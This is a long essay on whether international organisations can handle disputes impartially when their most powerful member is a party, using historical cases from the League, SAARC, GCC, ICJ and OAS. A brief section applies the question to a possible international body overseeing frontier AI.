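# Whether international bodies can keep their procedures when a leading state is a party to the dispute

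## The problem of a powerful member judging its own case

States create international organisations by treaty to make rules together and settle disputes under them. The founding texts usually promise all members equal treatment, but the members are very unequal, and most organisations depend on one or two of them for money, military force, markets or technology. Here, a leading state means the member with the most power in an organisation's region or field. When it makes a complaint or is the subject of one, it also helps to run the body that must handle the dispute.

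On 6 January 2026 the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States (OAS), made up of the member governments' ambassadors, met to discuss the US seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. US forces had captured them three days earlier and taken them to face charges in a US federal court. Colombia, Brazil, Chile, Guatemala, Uruguay and Mexico had asked for the session, according to Martí Noticias, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Colombia's deputy foreign minister called the operation a clear violation of international law, while Argentina's ambassador praised it. The US ambassador, Leandro Rizzuto, also spoke, saying that his country had arrested a drug trafficker and had not invaded anyone. Nobody spoke for Venezuela, because the OAS recognised no Venezuelan delegate. O Povo's *Reunião da OEA sobre Venezuela expõe divisão política no continente*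 (2026) reported that the meeting produced no negotiation, document or decision. Albert Ramdin, the OAS secretary general, had told the ambassadors that they must be "more than a forum for statements", according to Kaieteur News (2026).

### No one should judge their own case

At the UN Security Council the day before, Venezuela's delegate had objected that no state can make itself "judge, party and executor" (United Nations, 2026). The objection rests on a rule found in a Roman imperial decree of 376, which said that nobody shall decide his own case. In seventeenth-century England, the judge Edward Coke made the rule a maxim and applied it to the king, holding that he could not personally judge a dispute between himself and a subject.

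Inside a state, the rule against judging one's own case works because some authority stands above both parties. The rule has a limit even there, and the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought no court could stop Parliament if it plainly enacted something unreasonable. Every state is in roughly Parliament's position towards other states. It has no superior, and an international body can judge it only because it agreed to be judged, either in advance by treaty or for the particular dispute. A rule that stops a state from judging its own case therefore needs that state's agreement at some point, and a leading state usually has the least to lose by refusing.

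An early test came in 1925, when Britain and Turkey were disputing Mosul, a province on the border between Turkey and British-controlled Iraq. The 1923 Treaty of Lausanne had referred the question to the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which normally decided by unanimity. Turkey argued that no border could bind it without its consent, as the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, had assured its delegates during the treaty talks. Britain now argued the opposite. In an advisory opinion, the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Britain. It found that the Council could fix the border by a unanimous vote that didn't count the votes of the two parties, citing the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit". The Spectator (1925) took for granted that the interested parties would have no vote, and treated Curzon's assurance as an unfortunate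 slip.

The lawyer Valentin Jeutner argues in *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ's interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019) that the Court misapplied the rule. The rule exists to keep judges impartial, but the Council's members were political representatives facing a political dispute. Applied to politics, it would cancel the vote of everyone with a stake in a measure. The Court had remarked a few paragraphs earlier that resolutions on world peace could hardly pass against the will of the states that would bear most of the consequences. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the period, also thought the judges had made new law, but he admired them for trying to make the League work.

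Jeutner's argument is good against a general ban on interested voting, but weaker against the narrow rule the Court needed, which excluded only the votes of the two states whose border was in question. The aftermath supports him more strongly. Turkey withdrew from the proceedings and put off joining the League for almost ten years, and the Council chose not to apply the same reasoning when Japan invaded China in 1931. Britain, the leading state in the case, lost its vote but got the border it wanted, so Mosul did not show how a leading state would respond to a defeat under the rule.

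### Political organs, courts and secretariats

The Mosul dispute went through three different kinds of organ, and the maxim means something different in each.

The League Council was a political organ, a council or assembly whose delegates vote as their governments instruct. The OAS Permanent Council is another. Nobody expects these delegates to be impartial, and there are good reasons for the accused state to be present, since it can answer the charge and any settlement will need its cooperation. The problem arises when that state votes, especially if it has a veto, the power to block a decision by voting against it.

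The maxim that no one should judge their own case was made for courts and panels, whose members are individuals who decide under the law and give reasons. A leading state has no vote on the judgment, so its influence comes earlier, when it decides whether to accept the court's jurisdiction and when governments pick the judges. A formally impartial court may also fail to convince the losing side. Jeutner notes that four of the ten judges who heard the Mosul question came from countries that had fought alongside or helped Turkey's enemies only a few years before.

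An organisation's secretariat is its permanent staff, who serve the organisation and not a government. Some secretariats employ inspectors, and others send outside investigators, as the League did when General Laidoner investigated Turkish deportations in the Mosul area and reported to the Council. Inspectors and investigators establish facts but usually cannot give orders. They have no vote for a leading state to control, but they need a budget and permission to enter the places they are meant to examine.

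### What it means for a body to keep its procedures

A body keeps its procedures in a dispute with a leading state when it meets five conditions:

1. It hears the complaint, which means that the matter reaches the agenda and both sides can speak.
2. The party does not decide the case, whether by its vote, its veto or its hold over who sits in judgment.
3. The body gathers facts of its own and does not rely only on the speeches of the two sides.
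4. It gives a result with reasons. A dismissal counts, if the body explains it.
5. Its other work goes on: the budget passes, posts get filled, and unrelated programmes continue.

Whether a party judged its own case is a stricter test than whether the procedure was legal. Some founding treaties give a leading state a veto even over complaints against itself. A council that accepts such a veto follows its rules, but the party still decides the matter. The League Council did better on this test in the Mosul dispute. It heard both sides, did not count their votes, and had an investigator's report and a reasoned legal opinion before it. It lost Turkey's cooperation but continued its work.

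Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee a good outcome, because the leading state can still ignore the result. A body can also reach a sensible settlement through a private deal that meets none of them. Nathan (2010), in *The Peacemaking Effectiveness of Regional Organisations*, criticises scholars who call a regional organisation successful because it has treaties and protocols for keeping the peace. He would rather ask whether it prevented or ended any violence.

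Whether a regional organisation makes its region more peaceful is the better question for a study of peace, but Nathan acknowledges that it is hard to answer. Wars have many causes, and mediation by a regional body often runs alongside UN efforts, foreign pressure and military action. Nobody can observe how a region would have fared without its organisation. An organisation's real aims may also differ from its stated ones, so a body that shields a member from criticism over human rights could be doing exactly what its governments want. It is much easier to establish whether a council took up a complaint, who voted and whether anyone inspected the site. But this narrower test leaves open whether procedure matters at all when the strongest member can reject the result.

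### Whether institutions can constrain strong states

Political scientists fought over that question in the journal *International Security* in the mid-1990s, and the positions they took still mark out the ground.

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, gives the sceptical answer, known as realism. He starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, each state has some capacity to hurt the others, none can be certain what the others intend, all want to survive, and all think strategically about how to survive. States in that position fear one another, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals. When they consider a bargain, they ask whether they will gain and whether the other side will gain more. They still cooperate and set up institutions, which Mearsheimer defines as rules on how states should cooperate and compete,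 but the most powerful states shape those rules to keep or increase their share of power. NATO, in his account, was an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and the balance of power kept the peace in Europe. It follows that a leading state will take part in a hearing only as long as doing so does little harm to its power.

Like Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, treat states as self-interested and agree that nobody can enforce agreements from above. But they argue that self-interested states often miss bargains that would benefit all of them, because they lack information about what the others are doing or cannot trust their promises. Institutions supply some of this information and encourage reciprocity, since a state that breaks a rule today must deal with the same partners tomorrow over something else. One of their examples is Martin's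 study of the Falklands War of 1982. Britain wanted its partners in the European Community to impose sanctions on Argentina, and a link between the sanctions and the Community's budget bargaining helped to sustain their cooperation. Keohane and Martin also ask why governments spend so much on institutions that supposedly change nothing. Mearsheimer's answer, that American policymakers dislike realism and so deceive themselves, is hard to reconcile with a theory in which states calculate coldly.

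Britain in that example, though, was asking for help, not answering a charge. Two other pieces of Keohane and Martin's evidence come closer to the case of an accused leading state. Ronald Mitchell found that compliance with rules on oil pollution at sea depended on the kind of rule, and that requirements for ships' tanks greatly reduced deliberate discharges. This suggests that the design of rules matters, at least where the stakes are moderate. The European Court of Justice turned political disputes among member states into legal ones and extended European law further into their domestic systems than anyone had expected. Keohane and Martin do not claim that institutions work regardless of power, and they expect no cooperation where leaders see nothing to gain from it.

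In *Constructing International Politics*, Wendt (1995) shares all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions but denies that they lead to Mearsheimer's conclusions. He argues that what states want depends on how they understand one another. Five hundred British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones, so the number of weapons alone cannot explain how threatened a state feels. States that distrust each other enough to assume the worst are in a security dilemma, while states that trust each other to settle disputes without war form a security community. Either condition lasts only as long as states keep acting in ways that sustain it. On this view, a leading state may treat an adverse finding as a nuisance within a security community but as an attack when it faces a rival. Regular use of a procedure could slowly make states less inclined to see such findings as attacks.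 Wendt does not promise that it will, and he allows that states may be unable to escape a security dilemma.

Mearsheimer closed the exchange by saying that his critics had no solid evidence that institutions cause peace. Nathan, drawing on a five-year research project covering regional organisations from the European Union to the Arab League, thinks that claim is no longer tenable. He cites the African Union's 2008 peace agreement in Kenya, among other cases. But he also argues that a regional organisation, as a forum of states, can do only what its members decide, and that it works well over time only where they have both an interest in common action and enough shared values to trust one another. He rates the European Union as highly successful and the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, which contains India and Pakistan, as completely ineffectual. The successes he lists tend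 to be mediation in civil wars or between middling powers, which realists never denied a regional body could manage.

The disagreement has observable consequences. If Mearsheimer is right, a body's design should make little difference once a leading state cares about the result, because the state will find a way out of any rule. If Keohane and Martin are right, some designs should hold better than others against states of similar power, especially where the leading state will soon need the body again. Wendt would expect the same rules to hold among friends and fail among enemies. Keohane and Martin suggest looking for cases where power shifted quickly while institutions stayed the same, or where similar shifts met different institutions. They admit that no clean experiments of this kind exist.

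### Why the question arises for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies make them, nearly all in the United States or China. An international body that oversaw this work would depend on those two governments for access to the companies, their computing centres and much of the expertise, and one or the other would be a party to almost any serious dispute. The theory gives some reason to worry about such a pair, since Keohane and Martin concede that institutions don't matter when there are only two states and their interests conflict completely. They also cite Duncan Snidal's finding that fear of a rival's gains does much less harm to cooperation when more than two states are involved, or when the joint benefits are large. How serious the problem is for AI therefore depends partly on whether Washington and Beijing see a danger they would both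 make concessions to avoid, and partly on how much influence other states have.

### The steps of a dispute

A complaint against a leading state can fail at several points. First, a state has to get it onto a council's agenda or before a court with jurisdiction. In a political body, the members then have to decide whether the accused state may vote. If a court or panel decides the case, governments must have kept enough judges in office for it to sit. Someone has to establish the facts, and much of the evidence will be on the leading state's territory. If there is a ruling, the leading state has to obey it, or the other members have to find a penalty they can impose without doing themselves too much harm. Meanwhile, the organisation has to pass a budget and run its other programmes, often with the leading state's money.

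## Getting the complaint heard

A complaint against a leading state can proceed only if some body has the power to hear it. Governments decide whether to grant that power when they draft the founding treaty, often years before the dispute, and a leading state can ask for large concessions then because the others want it to join.

### An exclusion written into the charter

Seven South Asian states founded the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) in 1985, and Afghanistan joined in 2007. India has roughly three-quarters of the region's population and economy. Article X of the SAARC charter requires unanimity for decisions at every level and excludes "bilateral and contentious issues" from deliberations. A bilateral issue is one between two members, so the clause covers almost any complaint one member could bring against another.

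According to Nathan, India insisted on the clause because it feared that its neighbours would unite against it. It had reason to expect complaints. Sridharan (2008), in *Regional Organisations and Conflict Management*, describes Indian disputes with Pakistan over Kashmir, with Bangladesh over shared rivers, and with Nepal over trade and transit. India's foreign secretary, Shyam Saran, defended the arrangement in a speech in IDSA's *India and Its Neighbours* (2005). He said South Asian states had no common view of security because some of them saw the threat as coming from inside the region. He thought it made sense to put those differences aside and build trade and transport links, which would reduce mistrust over time. He also complained that some members wanted to use SAARC to counterbalance India or to settle disputes, and said India would not welcome a body meant to "limit its room for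 manoeuvre".

Pakistan wanted to take things in the opposite order. At the 1995 summit its president, Farooq Leghari, told the other leaders that SAARC had "not taken off" because of suspicions over unsettled political issues, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Pakistan has since proposed changing the charter so that SAARC can mediate between its members. This would give Pakistan an audience for its claim to Kashmir, but Sri Lanka also saw merit in the proposal. President Chandrika Kumaratunga said in 1998 that regional cooperation without some political consultation would be "rather tame". Bangladesh opposed any amendment despite its own quarrels with India, so India's neighbours were not united against it on this question.

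The clause kept complaints off the agenda, but quarrels between members still disrupted the association, because any government can stop a summit by staying away. In 1989 Sri Lanka objected to the Indian troops on its soil, and the summit was cancelled. Bad relations between India and Bangladesh disrupted the summits of 1992 and 2005. In 1999 India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and Pakistan's army then seized power. India refused to share a forum with the new military ruler, and the next summit came almost three years late. The charter calls for at least one summit a year, but Sridharan counts only fourteen in the first twenty-two years.

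In September 2016 gunmen attacked an Indian army base at Uri, in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and withdrew from the next SAARC summit, which Pakistan was about to host in Islamabad. Bangladesh, Bhutan and Afghanistan also withdrew, according to NDTV's *The SAARC Freeze*, and the summit never took place. SAARC has not held one since November 2014. The Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari writes in *Kathmandu, Islamabad and a Decade of Silence* that the foreign ministers last met formally in March 2016, although lower-level committees still meet and members still pay their dues.

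Each side blames the other. The Express Tribune's *The SAARC question* (2026), an editorial in a Pakistani newspaper, blamed SAARC's long dormancy almost entirely on Indian foreign policy. *SAARC's Revival Dilemma* (Bhuyan, 2026) reports that India's foreign ministry replied to similar talk that same month by saying everyone in South Asia knew which country was obstructing SAARC. President Mohamed Muizzu of the Maldives offered to mediate and, on a visit to Islamabad in October 2026, called for a summit as soon as possible. India has not changed its position, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Members push to revive SAARC, but India holds firm* (2026). It has put its effort into a group of Bay of Bengal states that does not include Pakistan.

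I would be wrong to pin all of this on the exclusion clause.

Much of the damage came from the requirement for unanimity, which would also have weakened a charter that allowed complaints. India might also have refused to join without the clause excluding disputes. But the long gap between summits counts against Saran's hope that economic links would reduce mistrust if members left their disputes outside. He conceded in 2005 that SAARC had not undertaken a single joint project in twenty years, though he blamed members' resistance to such projects. Chatham House's *How regionalism can be revived in South Asia* (2026) still defends a version of the idea, arguing that cooperation need not wait for summits and that trust built in easier areas can later help with sensitive ones. Even if that works, a state with a complaint has nowhere in the region to take it in the meantime. Leaders used to get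 around the clause partly by talking privately at summits, which helped to ease tensions after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but they lost that opportunity when the summits stopped.

### Procedures that nobody starts

A charter can also set up a dispute procedure that governments can ignore. The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is a group of six Arab monarchies, of which Saudi Arabia is by far the largest. Article 10 of its 1981 charter provides for a Commission for the Settlement of Disputes. The six rulers, sitting as the Supreme Council, create a commission when they think a dispute needs one, choose its members each time and receive its advice.

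On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, together with Egypt, cut relations with Qatar and closed their borders, ports and airspace to it. They accused Qatar of supporting terrorism and meddling in their affairs, which Qatar denied. Later that month they gave it ten days to meet thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera and of a Turkish military base. Three of the Gulf Cooperation Council's six members were blockading a fourth, and the Council's rulers never set up a commission to consider the dispute. The blockading states maintained that they had a sovereign right to cut ties, so they had no reason to seek an outside opinion.

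Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Sabah al-Ahmad al-Sabah, mediated instead, with American support. When he hosted the GCC summit that December, he suggested changing the charter to improve how disputes were handled. The blockade ended in January 2021 with the Al-Ula declaration, signed in Saudi Arabia, and Qatar kept both Al Jazeera and the Turkish base. Pinfari (2009), in *Nothing but Failure?*, found that individual member states had also carried out the earlier successful mediation credited to the GCC. Kuwait could carry messages without asking either side to accept a legal duty, which probably helped. But Qatar lived with the closures for three and a half years, and no GCC body ever examined the accusations against it or the legality of the blockade.

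Other regional organisations have left similar procedures unused. Pinfari (2013) notes in *Interregionalism and Multiparty Mediation* that the Organization of African Unity, the predecessor of the African Union, had a commission for mediation and arbitration that never met. The Arab League's founding pact lets its Council arbitrate or mediate by majority vote, but requires unanimity for measures against "aggression", which it doesn't define. Members described nearly every conflict as aggression, and that label could be enough to block action because it brought the conflict under the unanimity rule.

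Under a 1976 treaty, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a High Council made up of one minister from each member. The Council can act on a dispute only if all the parties agree to use it. In the case that came closest to testing it, the leading state wanted to use the Council but the smaller state refused.

Indonesia, ASEAN's largest member, and Malaysia both claimed Sipadan and Ligitan, two tiny islands off the coast of Borneo. In 1991 Indonesia seized a Malaysian fishing vessel and its thirteen crew near Sipadan, and the two countries' forces later had several stand-offs. Talks made little progress, and one meeting of the joint working group in January 1994 lasted only half an hour. That September Malaysia proposed going to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court and successor to the court that heard the Mosul question. Indonesia preferred the High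 Council, and the chief of its armed forces objected to bringing in outsiders who didn't understand the problem.

*Dispute Resolution through Third Party Mediation* (Salleh, 2007) gives Malaysia's reasons for refusing the High Council. Malaysia didn't want to burden its neighbours with a delicate case or damage its relations with them. It also doubted that they could be neutral, since it had territorial disputes with other ASEAN members too. The doubt was reasonable. The Philippines, which would have had a seat on the Council, later asked to intervene in the court case to protect its own claim to part of Borneo, and the judges refused.

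In October 1996, Indonesia's President Suharto agreed to take the dispute with Malaysia over the islands of Ligitan and Sipadan to the ICJ. The two governments then signed a special agreement that gave the judges power over this one dispute. In December 2002, the Court awarded both islands to Malaysia by sixteen votes to one, according to the summary of the ICJ's *Case Concerning Sovereignty over Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan* (2002). Thomas Franck, the judge Indonesia had chosen for the case, cast the only dissenting vote. Indonesia accepted the result.

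Indonesia, a leading state, agreed to a hearing, lost and complied. The islands were tiny, and Indonesia could have prevented the case by withholding its signature, so this is weak evidence about disputes in which a leading state has more to lose. The case does suggest that a smaller party may be safer with distant judges than with a council of neighbours who all have their own dealings with both sides.

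### Moving the case to a friendlier forum

On 18 June 1954 a force of Guatemalan exiles, armed and trained by the US Central Intelligence Agency, entered Guatemala from Honduras to overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz. His government complained to the UN Security Council, naming Honduras and Nicaragua as the aggressors. The United States kept its part in the operation secret. The US ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, held the Council's presidency that month.

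Lodge argued that the complaint belonged with the Organization of American States. He had a legal basis, because Article 52 of the UN Charter requires members to make every effort to settle local disputes through regional bodies before taking them to the Security Council. Latin American governments had themselves pressed for a strong regional role in the 1945 Charter negotiations. Guatemala replied that the invasion it faced was not a local dispute and that it had not yet ratified the OAS charter. Article 52 also preserves the right of any UN member to bring a dangerous situation to the Council. Guatemala also had practical reasons to avoid the OAS. In March, an inter-American conference in Caracas had adopted a US-backed declaration against communism in the Americas, and Guatemala had cast the only vote against it.

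When the Council met on 20 June, Brazil and Colombia proposed sending the complaint to the OAS. Ten of the eleven members voted in favour, but the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal. The Council then unanimously adopted a French text calling for an end to any action likely to cause bloodshed. The fighting went on, and Guatemala asked for another meeting. On 25 June the Council voted on whether to put the matter on its agenda. This was a procedural question, on which no member has a veto, so the United States needed the support or abstention of other members to block it. Four members voted yes, five voted no, and Britain and France abstained after the United States had pressed them not to support Guatemala. Adoption needed seven votes, so the matter was kept off the agenda. Árbenz resigned two days later, while an OAS fact-finding group was still preparing to visit the area.

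The American argument would have been stronger if the OAS had been ready to act at once. Sending a complaint to a regional body first makes sense when that body can deal with it in time, but an invasion can succeed while two organisations discuss which should take the case. The UN secretary general, Dag Hammarskjöld, wrote in his annual report that year that giving regional bodies a proper role should not deprive a member of its right to a hearing at the UN. The Council partly followed this principle in 1960, when Cuba complained about the United States. It put the complaint on its agenda and heard Cuba, then adjourned the question until the OAS had reported.

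Choosing between bodies in this way is known as forum shopping, and weaker states do it too. Pinfari warns that when several mediators are available, each has less influence, and a party that doesn't want peace can use the talks to buy time. But for a state facing its region's strongest member, another forum may offer the only chance of a hearing. During the blockade, Qatar took complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the UN's civil aviation agency and the ICJ. Whether they were heard depended on which agreements each of its opponents had signed.

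### Consent to courts

The ICJ can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented. They can sign a special agreement for a single case, as Indonesia and Malaysia did. They can consent in advance by joining a treaty that sends disputes about its meaning to the Court. Or each can make a standing declaration that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over future disputes with any other state that has done the same. Lawyers call jurisdiction accepted in advance "compulsory". About 75 of the UN's 193 members have made standing declarations. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has one in force; the United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s.

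States usually attach reservations to their declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, excluding certain subjects or opponents. India's declaration excludes disputes with other members of the Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories. When Pakistan sued India in 1999 over the shooting down of a naval aircraft, the ICJ found that this reservation left it without jurisdiction. Pakistan could not raise the matter in SAARC either. Britain changed its declaration in 2017, after the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament. It now accepts cases about nuclear weapons only if the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and take part.

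When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1946, it excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America", which let it decide for itself whether a case was domestic. The other side in a dispute can also use such a reservation. France had a similar one, and when it sued Norway over unpaid loans in the 1950s, Norway invoked France's reservation and the Court dismissed the case. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht argued in that case that a state which alone decides whether it is bound has accepted no obligation. When the United States sued Bulgaria over the shooting down of an Israeli airliner with Americans on board, Bulgaria invoked the American reservation, and the United States dropped the suit.

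Reservations also shaped Qatar's case at the ICJ. Qatar relied on the convention against racial discrimination, which sends disputes to the Court, but Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Egypt had made reservations to that clause, so Qatar could sue only the UAE. In 2021 the Court dismissed the case, finding that the convention did not cover differences of treatment based on current nationality.

The complaint about closed airspace got further. The blockading states had all joined the aviation treaty, which lets the civil aviation agency's council decide disputes about the treaty's rules. They objected that the real dispute concerned terrorism and interference, which an aviation body had no authority to judge. In 2020 the ICJ rejected this objection and held that the council could deal with the aviation dispute even though it was part of a larger political one. The ruling helps anyone designing a specialised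 body, because a leading state can almost always describe a technical complaint as part of a larger dispute.

A state can also try to keep a complaint from being heard by invoking a security exception, which allows it to depart from a treaty to protect its security. The wording of the exception determines who decides whether it applies. The main world trade agreement permits action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in circumstances that include war and other international emergencies. The United States has long maintained that these words leave the decision to the state concerned, because no government can let a trade panel decide what its security requires.

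WTO panels have taken a narrower view of the security exception. In 2019, a panel hearing Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on goods in transit held that panels could check for themselves whether an emergency existed and whether the measures had a plausible connection to it. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine met the test. A year later, another panel applied the same approach to Saudi Arabia. It accepted the exception for measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate service that copied the broadcaster's programmes, because it saw no plausible link between that failure and Saudi security. Under these decisions, a state keeps wide freedom in a real crisis, but a panel can still examine its security claim.

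### Broad or narrow jurisdiction

The designers of an international body have to decide how far to limit its jurisdiction to get leading states to join. A leading state may refuse to join if the body can hear the disputes that matter most. If the jurisdiction is narrow, the state may join but face complaints only about things it doesn't greatly mind.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea falls between the two. It makes outside settlement compulsory for many disputes but lets members exclude sensitive subjects, such as sea boundaries and military activities. China joined in 1996 and declared those exclusions ten years later, yet it still refused to take part when the Philippines began an arbitration in 2013. The United States never joined, mainly because of the rules on seabed mining. Optional exclusions therefore did not get either state to take part in the procedure. The WTO did better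 at the start, when both the United States and China accepted its compulsory dispute settlement. Membership gave them access to markets they valued, along with the security exception.

A narrow agreement to accept a court's jurisdiction can also be more useful than a broad one with many reservations. Pakistan's 1999 suit against India failed under the two countries' general declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction. In 2017 India sued Pakistan for denying consular access to Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a Pakistani military court had sentenced to death for spying. Both states had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about one consular treaty, without excluding cases against each other. The dispute was bitter but the legal question was small, and the Court heard the case and ruled largely for India. Because India brought the case and largely won, it doesn't show how India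 would have reacted to a defeat.

These cases suggest that a body overseeing frontier AI should give its members a short list of duties, and that any member should be able to start a case about those duties without the accused state having to consent again. The security exception would need the most care. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on security grounds, and both governments could call almost any question about their most capable models a security matter. If each could decide for itself when the exception applied, the body might have formal jurisdiction but be unable to hear any case. Letting outsiders review a state's security claim would protect the procedure better, but it would also give both governments a reason not to join.

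## What regional councils did when their strongest member was accused

The Organization of American States has a long record of dealing with complaints against a leading state, because the United States has sent troops into several member countries since the OAS began in 1948. On paper, the rules favour the accuser. The OAS charter forbids intervention in another state "for any reason whatever" and rules out even temporary military occupation. The United States has one vote, like every other member, and no veto.

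### The Dominican Republic, 1965

In April 1965 a group of Dominican army officers rose up to restore Juan Bosch, the elected president whom the military had overthrown in 1963. The government fell within a day, and the rebels and loyalist officers fought over the capital, Santo Domingo. On 28 April President Lyndon Johnson sent in the Marines without consulting the Organization of American States. He first said they would protect American citizens, and within days added that they would prevent a communist takeover. By mid-May more than 20,000 US troops were in the country.

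The OAS met the day after the landing and called for a ceasefire. On 1 May it sent a committee of five ambassadors to Santo Domingo, and they obtained a truce on 5 May. The United States also wanted the OAS to create an inter-American force, which would put US troops under the organisation's flag. Supporters said the troops were there anyway and a joint command would make them answerable to the whole region. Opponents said the OAS would be approving, after the fact, an intervention that its charter forbade.

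The members voted on 6 May. Fourteen were in favour, five (Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) were against, and Venezuela abstained. The resolution passed with exactly the two-thirds majority it needed. The fourteen votes in favour included those of the United States and the Dominican ambassador, whose government no longer existed.

Brazil supplied the force's commander and most of its Latin American soldiers, who never numbered more than about 2,000. Three ambassadors, led by the American Ellsworth Bunker, took over the political negotiations in June and got both sides to accept a provisional government in September. Joaquín Balaguer beat Bosch in an election the following June, and the last foreign troops left in September 1966.

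The OAS could claim some credit for the outcome. The fighting mostly stopped, a civilian government took over, and the occupation lasted less than seventeen months. Some officials in Washington had favoured the loyalist generals, and the need to keep other governments' support may have helped produce the compromise. But the accused state cast a deciding vote and its ambassador ran the mediation. The OAS never stated in a resolution whether the landing had been lawful.

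### Panama, 1989

Panama's military ruler, General Manuel Noriega, had once been an American ally. By 1989 he faced drug charges in US courts, and in May he annulled an election that his candidate had lost. An OAS mission failed to negotiate his departure, and on 20 December the United States invaded.

The OAS debated and negotiated for seventeen hours over the US invasion of Panama. Peru, Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Uruguay and Argentina drafted a resolution that called for an end to the fighting and the withdrawal of the invading troops, but set no date for the withdrawal. It passed by twenty votes to one, with six abstentions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OAS Voices 'Regret' on Panama Invasion*. The United States cast the only vote against. It had tried to have the invasion described as a "military action", but only Honduras and Costa Rica supported the change. Costa Rica and Guatemala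 proposed blaming Noriega for the chaos that led to the invasion, but lost by seven votes to two, with twelve abstentions.

The members chose the verb more carefully. In English they "deeply regretted" the intervention, while the Spanish text used *deplorar*, which is closer to "deplore". A US official told the newspaper that the sponsors had used the milder English word to win over the Caribbean members. Nicaragua had proposed a condemnation, but the council never formally considered it.

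A week later the UN General Assembly's *Effects of the military intervention by the United States of America* (1989) used much harsher language. It "strongly deplored" the invasion, called it a flagrant violation of international law and demanded an immediate withdrawal. The vote was 75 to 20, with 40 abstentions. About three-quarters of the OAS members who voted or abstained had backed the mild text, compared with only a little over half of those at the UN for the strong one. The two votes suggest that fewer governments will support a text if it is stronger. They do not show that the OAS was simply more timid, since its sponsors had kept almost every government in the region from siding with the United States.

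American officials complained that the resolution ignored Noriega, whom they saw as the root of the problem, and that the OAS had missed a chance to look beyond its old rule of non-intervention. Their argument had some force, because seven months of regional diplomacy had failed to move him. *A Hemisphere Feels Invaded*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, explained why governments that disliked Noriega still objected. Most foreign interventions in Latin America had come from the United States, which seemed to test the democratic record only of governments it had other reasons to dislike. It had neither regional approval nor a request from neighbouring countries when it invaded Panama, whereas it had sought approval after its 1965 intervention and could point to a request from neighbouring islands before it invaded Grenada in 1983.

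The resolution had little visible effect. Noriega surrendered on 3 January 1990, and the troops sent for the invasion went home in February on Washington's timetable. Still, the members had heard the case, rejected the American wording and outvoted the United States to pass a call for withdrawal that did not require its consent.

### Venezuela, 2026

The Permanent Council of the Organization of American States did not get that far after the US seized Nicolás Maduro. The start was promising because Colombia happened to hold the chair and could call the urgent session itself, with five other governments as sponsors. Colombia did so under some pressure. La Nación's *Consejo de la OEA guarda minuto de silencio por víctimas de violaciones* reported that President Donald Trump had called Colombia's president a drug trafficker and "the next one", and Colombia's delegate used part of his speech to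 reject the threat.

The members split roughly three ways. Brazil, Colombia, Honduras and Mexico defended Venezuela's sovereignty and, according to Martí Noticias, avoided the question of whether Maduro had been a legitimate president. Chile, Guatemala, Peru and Uruguay said he had not been but also rejected the use of force. O Povo counted Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Paraguay as defenders of the operation, and Dareece Polo reported in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that Trinidad and Tobago also signalled support for Washington. Bolivia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Panama spoke mainly about restoring democracy and did not publicly object to the operation. According to La Estrella de Panamá, Panama's ambassador focused on Venezuela's disputed 2024 election and said that ignoring the voters' will would legitimise fraud.

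The eight governments that objected were well short of a majority, and four of them did not want to be seen defending Maduro. In 1989 the region's governments disliked Noriega but still agreed on non-intervention. By 2026 they no longer agreed on it, so the United States did not have to defeat a resolution. Trump's threats may have kept some governments quiet, but several that publicly supported the operation had opposed Maduro for years and probably meant what they said.

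Venezuela's lack of a delegate at the meeting went back to 2017, when Maduro announced that the country was leaving the OAS. The organisation stopped recognising his government after the 2018 election. For a time it seated a delegate chosen by the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, but nobody replaced that delegate when Guaidó's movement faded. The day before the OAS meeting, Venezuela had been able to state its case at the UN Security Council, where even France said the operation broke the ban on using force, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

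The council's one collective act was a minute's silence, held at Peru's request, in memory of the victims of human rights abuses under Maduro. Radio Universidad de Chile reported that the secretary general, Albert Ramdin, offered to help with talks on a democratic transition, and that the meeting closed with a promise to keep following events. Trinidad and Tobago's foreign ministry called the session an "exchange of views" in *Intervention Delivered by Delegation of the Republic of Trinidad and Tobago* (2026). It is unclear whether the council later adopted a text on the operation.

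The OAS could still act on other subjects. In August 2026 it voted to call an urgent meeting of foreign ministers about Nicaragua, a small and isolated state that had left the organisation in 2023, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *International body votes to convene emergency meeting over Nicaragua* (2026). In November the Permanent Council called a special session on collective measures, short of armed action, against organised crime, as Montero reported in *OEA convoca sesión extraordinaria para abordar medidas colectivas contra el crimen organizado*.

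### Egypt and the Arab League

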